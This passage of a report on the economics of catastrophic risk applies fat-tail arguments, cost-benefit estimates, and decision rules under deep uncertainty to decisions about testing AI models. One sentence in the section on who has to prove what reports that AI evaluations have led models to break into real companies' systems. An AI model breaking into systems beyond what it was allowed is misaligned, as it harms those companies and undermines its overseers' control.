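Even if every individual's utility has a limit, a whole society's might not. Millner shows this by giving people different degrees of aversion to disaster. In his model, a person with aversion φ (phi) who consumes *c* has utility

*U* = −(*v* + *c*)^(−φ)

where *v* is a small positive number that keeps utility finite even when consumption is zero. Suppose *v* is 0.1. At zero consumption, a person with φ = 1 has a utility of −10, one with φ = 2 has −100 and one with φ = 3 has −1,000. Each step up in φ multiplies the loss by 10.

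Suppose that very averse people are rare, so that each step up in φ divides their share of the population by about 2.7. In this example, once consumption falls to about 27% of today's level, the loss grows faster with φ than the number of people shrinks. The total loss therefore becomes infinite long before anyone's consumption reaches zero.

Millner concludes that a society's willingness to pay can depend heavily on its most fearful members. Nordhaus argues that low spending on asteroid defense shows how little people care about remote catastrophes. Millner replies that the few people who decided that spending probably did not include the most fearful.

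The example shows that averages can mislead, but it is a weak argument for an infinite loss. Any real population has a most fearful member, so its total loss is finite. The result also depends on adding different people's utilities on a common scale, which lets one person's terror outweigh the preferences of millions. Many people would reject this way of making public decisions.

A catastrophe may also change the size of the population. Millner points out that under Weitzman's formula, the value of a future effectively depends on the average utility of the people alive in it. Adding a person whose life is worse than not living could then count as an improvement, if everyone else's life was even worse. Millner prefers a rule that adds up how far each person's utility is above a fixed level, and he finds that this gives catastrophes less weight. Choosing such a rule is an ethical decision,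 so more data about the tail won't settle it.

A society that faces several possible catastrophes cannot treat each as its only problem. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would be worth 10% of national income to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of income, so people must be willing to pay less for each. Weitzman answers that other threats don't make any one of them less dangerous, and suggests making a rough estimate for each of the half-dozen or so serious candidates. Each does need its own estimate, as Weitzman says, but Pindyck is right that the estimates have to fit into one budget.

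### Waiting to learn more

Some critics, including Nordhaus, argue that people don't need to insure against the whole tail now, because they can change course if the news is bad. Weitzman agrees that this would make the problem much simpler if the damage were quick to reverse, but damage from carbon dioxide is not. If the concentration of carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the concentration would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before the industrial revolution.

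AI systems vary in how easily a company can withdraw them. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, so it can release the model cautiously and watch for trouble. It can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) other people have already downloaded. The argument for waiting to see whether problems appear, instead of testing beforehand, is therefore much weaker for open releases. It also fails for any disaster that would happen faster than people could respond.

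### Fat tails in climate models

Whether any of this changes a policy is partly an empirical question. Besides weak and strong tail dominance, Nordhaus describes tail irrelevance, where rare events make little or no difference to the answer. The table applies all three to his example of planners deciding how far from an earthquake fault people may build. The distances for strong tail dominance are his, and the others are illustrative.

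| Rarest earthquake considered (yearly chance) | Tail irrelevance | Weak tail dominance | Strong tail dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 m | 160 m | 200 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 m | 190 m | 400 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 m | 200 m | 1,000 m |

Under weak tail dominance, rare earthquakes double the distance, but the planners can still write a rule.

Climate models in their standard form tend toward tail irrelevance, partly because of how economists built them. Frank compares DICE, FUND and PAGE, three models that the US government used to estimate the damage from carbon dioxide. Only PAGE treated the damage from a given amount of warming as uncertain. DICE and FUND each used a single damage curve, and FUND's was the most optimistic.

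In *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010) gave the climate's response to carbon dioxide in the DICE model a fat tail and changed the formula for damage. Together the changes could produce economic disaster, but neither could alone. This fits Millner's condition, in which the thickness of the tail and the steepness of damage both matter.

Frank also reports results from the economist Simon Dietz, who put fat tails into PAGE and assumed that people could lose at most 99% of their consumption. The table shows the estimated damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide, in 2008 dollars. The time preference is the yearly rate at which the model discounts future people's wellbeing.

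| Emissions | Time preference | Relative risk aversion | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0.1% | 1 | $21 | $445 | $1,862 |
| Business as usual | 1.5% | 3 | $5 | $346 | $1,359 |
| Held to 550 parts per million | 0.1% | 1 | $27 | $378 | $1,741 |
| Held to 550 parts per million | 1.5% | 3 | $4 | $224 | $335 |

The US government's estimate from PAGE, with emissions held to the same 550 parts per million, averaged about $43. Part of the gap comes from the government's higher discount rate, so fat tails don't explain all of it. Moving from the first pair of discounting settings to the second lowers the mean by 22% under business as usual and by 41% with emissions held down. Both the tail and the discount rate matter in these runs, although Weitzman had argued that the tail could matter more.

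The results are finite partly because Dietz capped the loss. With relative risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth a million times as much as before the loss to people left with 1% of their consumption, but only 1,000 times as much to people left with 10%. A different cap could change the results considerably.

Other work also suggests weak tail dominance. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less. He notes that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, are just as unlikely. An analyst would miss much of the problem by ignoring these climate outcomes, but can include them and still calculate an answer. De Bruin and Krishnamurthy built a bounded utility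 formula into a later version of DICE so that the model could handle fat tails.

These models show that plausible limits can leave the tail important without making it decisive. They can't rule out strong tail dominance in the real climate, because their builders chose the limits that keep the answers finite. For AI, nobody has a comparable model with an agreed formula for damage, so even this much evidence is missing.

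### Who has to prove what

Neither side can measure the tail, so much depends on what an analyst should assume without that evidence. In his 2009 paper, Weitzman put the burden of proof on anyone who does a cost-benefit analysis without considering that the tail might matter more than the discount rate. He wrote that such an analyst should be ready to explain why the fat tail is not relevant in practice.

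Nordhaus thinks the dismal theorem is overstated. It holds only if the tail is very fat, consumption can approach zero and the utility formula has no limit, and he sees no reason to presume such an unusual combination. He concludes that nobody has yet found a case of strong tail dominance, in climate change or elsewhere. But he doesn't rule it out, and he lists other possible cases, from financial meltdowns to "robotic enslavement". In the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he finds no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

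Weitzman grants that Nordhaus is essentially right about the three conditions, but calls the burden of proof a "subjective judgement". He argues that to defend gradual climate policy, Nordhaus has to assume the tail is thin even after allowing for every doubt about his own formulas, and that this is also a strong assumption. In reply to the complaint about utility, Weitzman argues that Nordhaus uses the same type of formula in DICE, so if it breaks down in extreme cases, Nordhaus's own results are also in doubt.

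Weitzman's best argument is about what to do when two experts seem equally credible. If one says a house needs fire insurance and the other says it doesn't, the owner should lean toward buying it rather than flip a coin, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than wrongly buying it. The two warming curves in the previous section show how strong this effect can be. The power law gave a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, and the bell curve gave 0.00007%. Someone who thinks each curve is equally likely to be right should put the chance at 0.7%, which is 10,000 times the bell curve's figure. Even someone who gives the power law only a 1% chance of being right should use about 0.014%, which is 200 times the bell curve's figure.

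Frank makes a similar case on ethical grounds. He argues that when the evidence is consistent with both a fat and a thin tail, economists who advise governments should consider which mistake would do more harm. Overspending on climate policy is costly but manageable, while underspending could be catastrophic. He admits that this works only if the analyst sets an upper limit on what a society would pay, because otherwise the precaution could itself become a disaster.

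The insurance argument is weaker if the protection is dangerous too, and AI evaluations have already led models to break into real companies' systems. Weitzman accepts the general point and says analysts should weigh the fat tail of a proposed solution, such as the chance that buried carbon dioxide escapes, against the fat tail of the problem. For AI, a developer who leaves civilization-scale outcomes out of a calculation should have to explain why. A regulator who relies on those outcomes to justify a test should have to explain how the test would make them less likely, after counting any danger from the test itself.

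## How much to pay against a small chance of catastrophe

If the loss is finite and analysts can at least guess how much a safety measure would lower the risk, they can use ordinary valuation to work out how much to pay for it. For the largest catastrophes, this can justify spending a great deal, even if analysts count only the deaths of people now alive.

### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley asked what the US government should spend to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. They started from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is steady. The average American would then have about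 a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

They then listed things the government could buy. Most of the money would go to biodefense, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. Reducing nuclear risk would take up to $10 billion over the decade, and AI safety and governance up to another $10 billion. The total came to about $320 billion, which they rounded up to $400 billion.

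| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000) |
| Cut in each American's risk of death, if 5 in 9 people would die | about 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7% | $646 billion |

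The package therefore passes, since each American would pay about $1,200 for a benefit worth about $1,960, or 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package would pass even if we ignored the benefits to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious numbers. Their $7 million per life was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, and 7% was the highest discount rate that federal guidance recommended. They consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate of how much the package cuts the risk. With that estimate, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

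Ord's estimates matter less here because the benefit depends on how much risk the package removes, not on how much there was to begin with. The result therefore depends on Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the package removes 0.1 percentage points of risk, a figure nobody has measured. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that all fit the present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the package breaks even at 0.062 percentage points. If the true figure were half of what they assume, the cautious version would fail.

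Their argument about ordinary pandemics has better support. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Someone still has to judge whether those measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but the 1% comes from history, and there is no similar record for AI catastrophes.

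A second weakness is that the calculation shows only the package's average return. Suppose the first $200 billion lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points and the second $200 billion by only 0.01. The first half is then worth $581 billion and the second $65 billion. The whole package is still worth more than its $400 billion cost, but the government should buy only the first half. Shulman and Thornley expect some measures in the package to do much better than the average, which implies that others do worse.

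The answer also depends on who pays. A country with a fifth of America's population that put the same dollar value on a life would gain only about $129 billion for its own citizens, so it should not buy the package alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost.

At the cautious values, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. This report's example of a $2 million test would need to lower it by only about 1 in 320 million. No experiment could show whether a test meets that requirement, even though it looks easy to meet.

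### Spending on AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark for AI. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to the pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Jones notes that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify spending 5% of GDP a year, but only if the money removed the whole risk.

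To allow for spending that works imperfectly, Jones built a model in which AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If the country spends a total of *g* years' worth of GDP on prevention before then, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × (1 − ξ)^*g*

Here δ (delta) is the risk without spending, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that money can remove, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case δ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending that much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

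With these numbers, Jones found that the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. When he ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose, the best share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The runs with zero spending show how much the best amount depends on how effective the spending is. By his approximate rule, spending nothing is best if the product of ξ, the number of years, and what people would pay to remove the avoidable risk is less than 1. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would drop from 15.8% of GDP to nothing, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two cases.

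The size of the recommended spending is also a problem. The table compares its cost per person over the ten years with the value of the risk it removes, using Jones's own figures of $85,000 for GDP per person and $10 million per life.

| Assumption changed | Best yearly share of GDP in the model | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value per person | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.33 | $33,000 | $134,000 |
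| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $11,000 | $71,000 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 | $80,000 | $197,000 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.07 | $7,000 | $50,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 | $7,000 | $61,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.43 | $43,000 | $106,000 |

The cost is more than twice the benefit in every row. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. The abstract of the published Jones chapter still concludes that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

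AI safety could still be a good investment after this correction. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the lower of the median answers put the risk at 5%. At that risk, the first dollar would buy about $2 of benefit. The first dollars could also be far more productive than his formula assumes, because a developer can fix a known flaw for much less than a year's GDP.

The two studies disagree about how far spending lowers the risk. Under Jones's formula, $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for the same money. The comparison is loose, since Jones considers only extinction from AI, while Shulman and Thornley include pandemics and nuclear war. Still, a factor of 20 is enough to reverse either study's conclusion. A developer or regulator who cites one of them to settle whether an evaluation is worth its cost is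 therefore relying on that study's assumption about how effective the spending is.

### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Even a reliable estimate for AI would not settle how much to spend on it, because the estimates for separate dangers have to fit into one budget, as Pindyck showed with his twelve catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2019) estimate in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that avoiding major pandemics alone would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

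An earlier paper, *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), showed that judging each danger separately can mislead even when people could afford to avert them all. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless averted, and each will halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up 35% of their consumption, now and later. Relative risk aversion is 2, so the utility of consuming *c* is −1/*c*, and numbers closer to zero are better.

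| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People do best by averting only one of the two catastrophes, even though separate analyses would approve both projects. They would pay up to 40% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone, and the price is 35%. Once they have averted one, they expect to be richer later, so losing half of their future consumption would hurt less than before. They would then give up at most 33% of what they have left to avert the second, which is less than its price.

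For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert the willingness to pay *w* and the cost *t* of each project, both as shares of consumption, into utility:

*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − α) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *t*)^(1 − α) − 1

As before, α is relative risk aversion, here assumed to be above 1. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

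They summarize this as "benefits add, costs multiply". As a society takes on more projects, the multiplying costs eventually outgrow the benefits.

Starting with the best project and working down the list can also go wrong. Suppose averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while averting each of two others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. With α = 2, averting only the first scores 1.33, the highest of any single project. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two cheaper ones scores 1.41, so a society that started with the highest-scoring project would choose the wrong set.

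Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they describe as rough and largely illustrative. With α = 2, society should avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With α = 4, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. In both cases, averting any one of the seven would be worth more than it costs if it were the only danger.

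An AI evaluation costs far too little to change a country's total consumption, so a regulator can judge it without searching through every combination of projects. But larger projects still affect how much the evaluation must be worth. If society paid for the five projects chosen at α = 2, the rule implies that any small extra measure would have to be worth about 1.45 times its cost when judged alone. The $400 billion package, with its cautious ratio of 1.6, would meet that threshold only narrowly.

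### The collider and the 120 deaths

All these calculations involve risks of at least 1 in several thousand. Physicists had to consider much smaller ones when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to open its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

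Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If those collisions made killer strangelets, the strangelets would destroy some stars and might already have destroyed the Moon. From the observed rate of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was less than 2 in 100 million. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

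The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the world's population:

(2 ÷ 100,000,000) × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. People generally dislike risk, and he assumes that losing *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as losing one, so a gamble with 120 expected deaths should be at least as unacceptable as 120 certain deaths. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. That group had originally called even weaker bounds "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it.

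Kent stresses that an upper bound on a risk is different from an estimate of it. The evidence from the stars was consistent with a risk of exactly zero. When a bound has to reassure people by itself, he asks whether they would still go ahead if they knew the true risk was that high. The same test is useful for AI. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time, which is not very reassuring if a single failure could be disastrous.

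To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to the whole world gives a maximum yearly risk of about 1 in 10^15. If future generations count equally, and humanity might last a billion years, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

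The main objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of an experiment. The Department of Transportation now values preventing a death at $14.2 million. At that rate 120 deaths cost $1.7 billion, so an ordinary balancing test could approve a collider whose discoveries were worth more. Kent accepts part of this objection but replies that it changes the claim, because Brookhaven's defenders had said the risk was negligible, not that the physics was worth 120 lives. He is right, though his argument supports demanding better evidence more strongly than any particular limit.

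Others argued that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps 1 in a billion per year. Kent answers that the fact that everyone will die eventually doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year.

### Should tiny chances decide everything?

Kent's two limits differ by a factor of 10 million only because one includes future people. Philosophers have studied whether a rational person must let a large enough possible loss decide a choice, however unlikely that loss is.

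*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems sensible, but accepting 50,000 of them seems absurd, because the person would then almost certainly die that night and have a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years.

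They prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has to accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness.** For any certain benefit, some large enough prize is better even at a tiny probability.
- **Timidity.** Sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a very slight drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

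The same choice arises for losses. A regulator who is reckless about losses would accept the certain deaths of a million people to avoid a 1 in 10^21 chance of a sufficiently larger disaster. Such a regulator could never finish comparing AI evaluations by their effects on likely harms, because some remote scenario with a larger loss would always matter more.

Recklessness has a further problem if some outcomes might be infinitely good or bad. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories then rank any chance of an infinite gain above every finite gain. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, still accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that people who reject it must turn down attractive trades and either rank similar gambles inconsistently or react absurdly to tiny differences in probability. He also argues that their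 choices must depend on distant events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. He defends this last argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has a limit, but this makes ancient Egypt relevant to decisions today. The earlier reply to Weitzman limited how bad poverty or death could be for one person. To stop tiny chances of vast losses from dominating decisions, a theory also has to limit how bad it is to lose more and more people. Suppose the badness of deaths levels off as the total across all of history rises. If archaeologists then discovered that an ancient plague had killed far more people than they thought, governments would have less reason to prevent a new one. That seems wrong, since the old deaths make no difference to the people now at risk. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that harm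 has a limit, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, instead of limiting value. This fits how most people live, since few plan for a shark attack. The drawback is an abrupt jump at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the devil's 13,808th ticket counts in full and the 13,809th is worthless, though it offers ten times as many years at almost the same probability.

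If the person rejects transitivity, they could approve every trade and still prefer the original ticket to the last one. But someone with such preferences could pay a little for each swap and end up with the ticket they started with.

Some philosophers prefer not to choose a general rule. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that people can reasonably set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. A summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position in which a person may have no settled preference between a safe option and a long shot. Both positions seem reasonable for an individual but help a regulator less, because a developer who must pay for a test is entitled to know why the risk was large enough to count.

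### Splitting a risk to get under a cutoff

The result of a rule that ignored every risk below 1 in a million would depend on how somebody described the risk. Monton's approach might still appeal to a regulator, because such a rule would be easy to write.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its model to start an epidemic. That is 100 times the cutoff of 1 in a million, so the rule requires a test. The developer then divides the danger into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, by pathogen and starting location. Each scenario has a 1 in 10 million chance, which is below the cutoff, so the developer ignores them all. The rule no longer requires a test, even though the total danger is the same.

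Splitting can happen without bad intent. If companies release 1,000 models a year and each has an independent 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, every release is below the cutoff. Together they carry a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000.

The obvious fix is to add up related risks before applying the cutoff, but then someone has to decide which risks are related. The total might cover one model, all of a company's models or the whole industry, over a year or a century. If the group is wide enough, the total for almost any danger would exceed the cutoff, and the rule would exclude almost nothing.

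A more careful version ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the extreme ends, so dividing an outcome into smaller ones makes no difference. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise procedures of this kind still fail, because they either let tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate or lead to circular preferences. Letting the cutoff vary with the situation brings back the same two problems.

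Governments can avoid much of this trouble without a cutoff by limiting whose losses they count. At $14.2 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion. A $2 million test would then be worth its cost only if it lowered the chance of that outcome by at least about 1 in 2.4 billion. Dividing the danger into scenarios doesn't change this threshold, because the expected losses add up to the same total.

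This amounts to accepting a limit on value under which future generations count for little or nothing. Shulman and Thornley defend that limit for governments on democratic grounds. They argue that a policy giving overwhelming weight to people who might never exist could demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. They would still let citizens choose to pay more for the distant future, for example by funding refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

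Even so, nobody can estimate a chance as small as 1 in 2.4 billion, whether it is the chance that a test prevents a catastrophe or the chance that it causes one.

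## Choosing when no probability can be defended

Regulators have to make decisions about AI evaluations even when nobody can defend a probability of disaster. Economists have discussed this problem since 1921, when Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished such uncertainty from ordinary risk. Gamblers can calculate their odds at roulette, but Keynes thought nobody could do the same for the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

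The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what regulators should do when they can't defend a single probability. Under what he calls pure uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but know nothing about their probabilities. Under bounded uncertainty, they know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 5%.

Deep uncertainty is a different problem from a fat tail, though a danger can have both. Nordhaus, for instance, could measure much of the fat tail in past economic disasters. Sunstein gives an example of deep uncertainty without a fat tail. An urn holds 250 balls, some blue and some green. You win $1,000 if you draw blue and pay $1,000 if you draw green, but nobody will tell you how many there are of each. You have no idea of the odds, but you can't lose more than $1,000.

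### Five ways to choose

Suppose a developer has built a model that is either benign or dangerous, and nobody knows how likely each is. The payoffs in this table are invented and in billions of dollars.

| | Model is benign | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release untested | 100 | −1,000 |
| Evaluate first | 95 | −50 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Evaluating a benign model costs $5 billion, mostly in benefits lost to delay. If the model is dangerous, the evaluation and resulting fixes prevent 95% of the loss.

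Under a rule called maximin, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the developer never releases the model. An optimist could instead use maximax, which compares the best outcomes, and release the model untested.

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If the model is benign, evaluating first is 5 worse than releasing it untested, and never releasing it is 100 worse. If the model is dangerous, releasing it untested is 1,000 worse than never releasing it, and evaluating first is 50 worse. The maximum regrets are therefore 1,000 for releasing untested, 100 for never releasing and 50 for evaluating first, so the developer evaluates first.

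A fourth rule, which economists call α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. The developer gives the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best outcome a weight of 1 − α, choosing a higher α the more pessimistic they are.

The fifth method is to calculate expected value over a range of probabilities and see whether the same option is always best. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it untested is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and evaluating first is worth 95 − 145*p*. Evaluating first is best if *p* is between about 0.5% and 65.5%.

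| Rule | Release untested | Evaluate first | Never release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | −50 | 0 | Never release |
| Maximax (best outcome) | 100 | 95 | 0 | Release untested |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | Evaluate first |
| Best and worst cases, equal weights | −450 | 22.5 | 0 | Evaluate first |
| Expected value, 0.1% chance of danger | 98.9 | 94.9 | 0 | Release untested |
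| Expected value, 10% chance of danger | −10 | 80.5 | 0 | Evaluate first |
| Expected value, 70% chance of danger | −670 | −6.5 | 0 | Never release |

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Under this rule, the developer would have to hold the model back even if a benign model were worth $100 trillion and evaluation reduced the worst possible loss to one dollar.

A stranger flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model and build defenses against others like it, which would lose $20 billion if such models are benign and gain $60 billion if they are dangerous. The largest regrets, in billions of dollars, are now 1,060 for releasing untested, 110 for evaluating first, 100 for never releasing and 120 for building defenses. Under minimax regret, the developer should now never release the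 model, even though the payoffs of the original three options have not changed.

Some people try to avoid the problem by treating every possibility as equally likely, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The example shows why. If "benign" and "dangerous" each have a 50% chance, the developer should evaluate first. But someone could split "dangerous" into models that help start epidemics and models that help attack computer networks. With three equally likely possibilities, the chance of danger rises to two thirds, evaluating first is worth −1.7, and the developer should never release.

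The weighted rule also requires a number. With only two outcomes, α works exactly like a probability of danger, and the developer should evaluate first if α is between 0.5% and 65.5%. But α is an attitude that an official can choose openly, whereas a probability is a claim about the world that may be false. Farber likes the rule for this reason. He says it leaves officials with three questions that voters can understand: what the best plausible outcome is, what the worst plausible outcome is, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them.

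Farber also applies the rule to rival scientific models. If one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say which is right, an official with an α of 0.7 would plan for about $7.3 billion.

### How good the evaluation has to be

Evaluating first does well in the example because the evaluation is cheap and effective. Let *c* be the benefit that evaluating gives up if the model is benign, and *D* the loss that remains after evaluation if the model is dangerous. Evaluating first has the highest expected value if the chance of danger is between

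*c* / (*c* + 1,000 − *D*) and (100 − *c*) / (100 − *c* + *D*)

| Benefit given up (*c*) | Remaining loss (*D*) | Evaluate first if the chance of danger is between | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.5% and 65.5% | Evaluate first |
| 50 | 50 | 5% and 50% | Evaluate first |
| 5 | 500 | 1% and 16% | Never release |
| 5 | 900 | 4.8% and 9.5% | Never release |
| 50 | 500 | No range | Never release |

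In the last row, the evaluation prevents half of the loss but also half of the benefit, and no probability makes it the best choice. More generally, evaluating first can be best only if it prevents a larger share of the loss than of the benefit. A regulator can check this without knowing the probability of danger.

The third row is the most worrying for AI. The evaluation is still cheap, but it prevents only half the loss, so the range shrinks by about three quarters and evaluating is no longer the minimax-regret choice. Known evaluation costs are mostly small unless a release has to wait, so the result depends more on whether the tests work than on what they cost.

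Farber recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at RAND developed. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for policies that do well in most of them. They then identify the conditions under which the best policies fail, redesign the policies and repeat. For AI, they might find that evaluation fails when tests miss too much, and add a limited, reversible release. The method doesn't need a probability for each set of assumptions, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions are plausible enough to include.

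### When to plan for the worst

Most serious defenders of maximin restrict it to special cases. According to Sunstein, the philosopher John Rawls thought the rule was plausible when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept some of the alternatives' possible outcomes.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or are shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the worst case must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

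Sunstein considers the objection that the rule is trivial, since everyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but real precautions cost much more. He accepts much of this. Removing the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth, so Rawls's second condition often fails. Economists also object that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on knowing the probabilities. It has force if people know that every probability in the range is tiny, but not if they know nothing about the probabilities.

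The economist Milton Friedman denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that people act as if they assign a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities, but that doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Sunstein is right, but his reply doesn't resolve the difficulty for regulators, whose decisions will also imply some probability.

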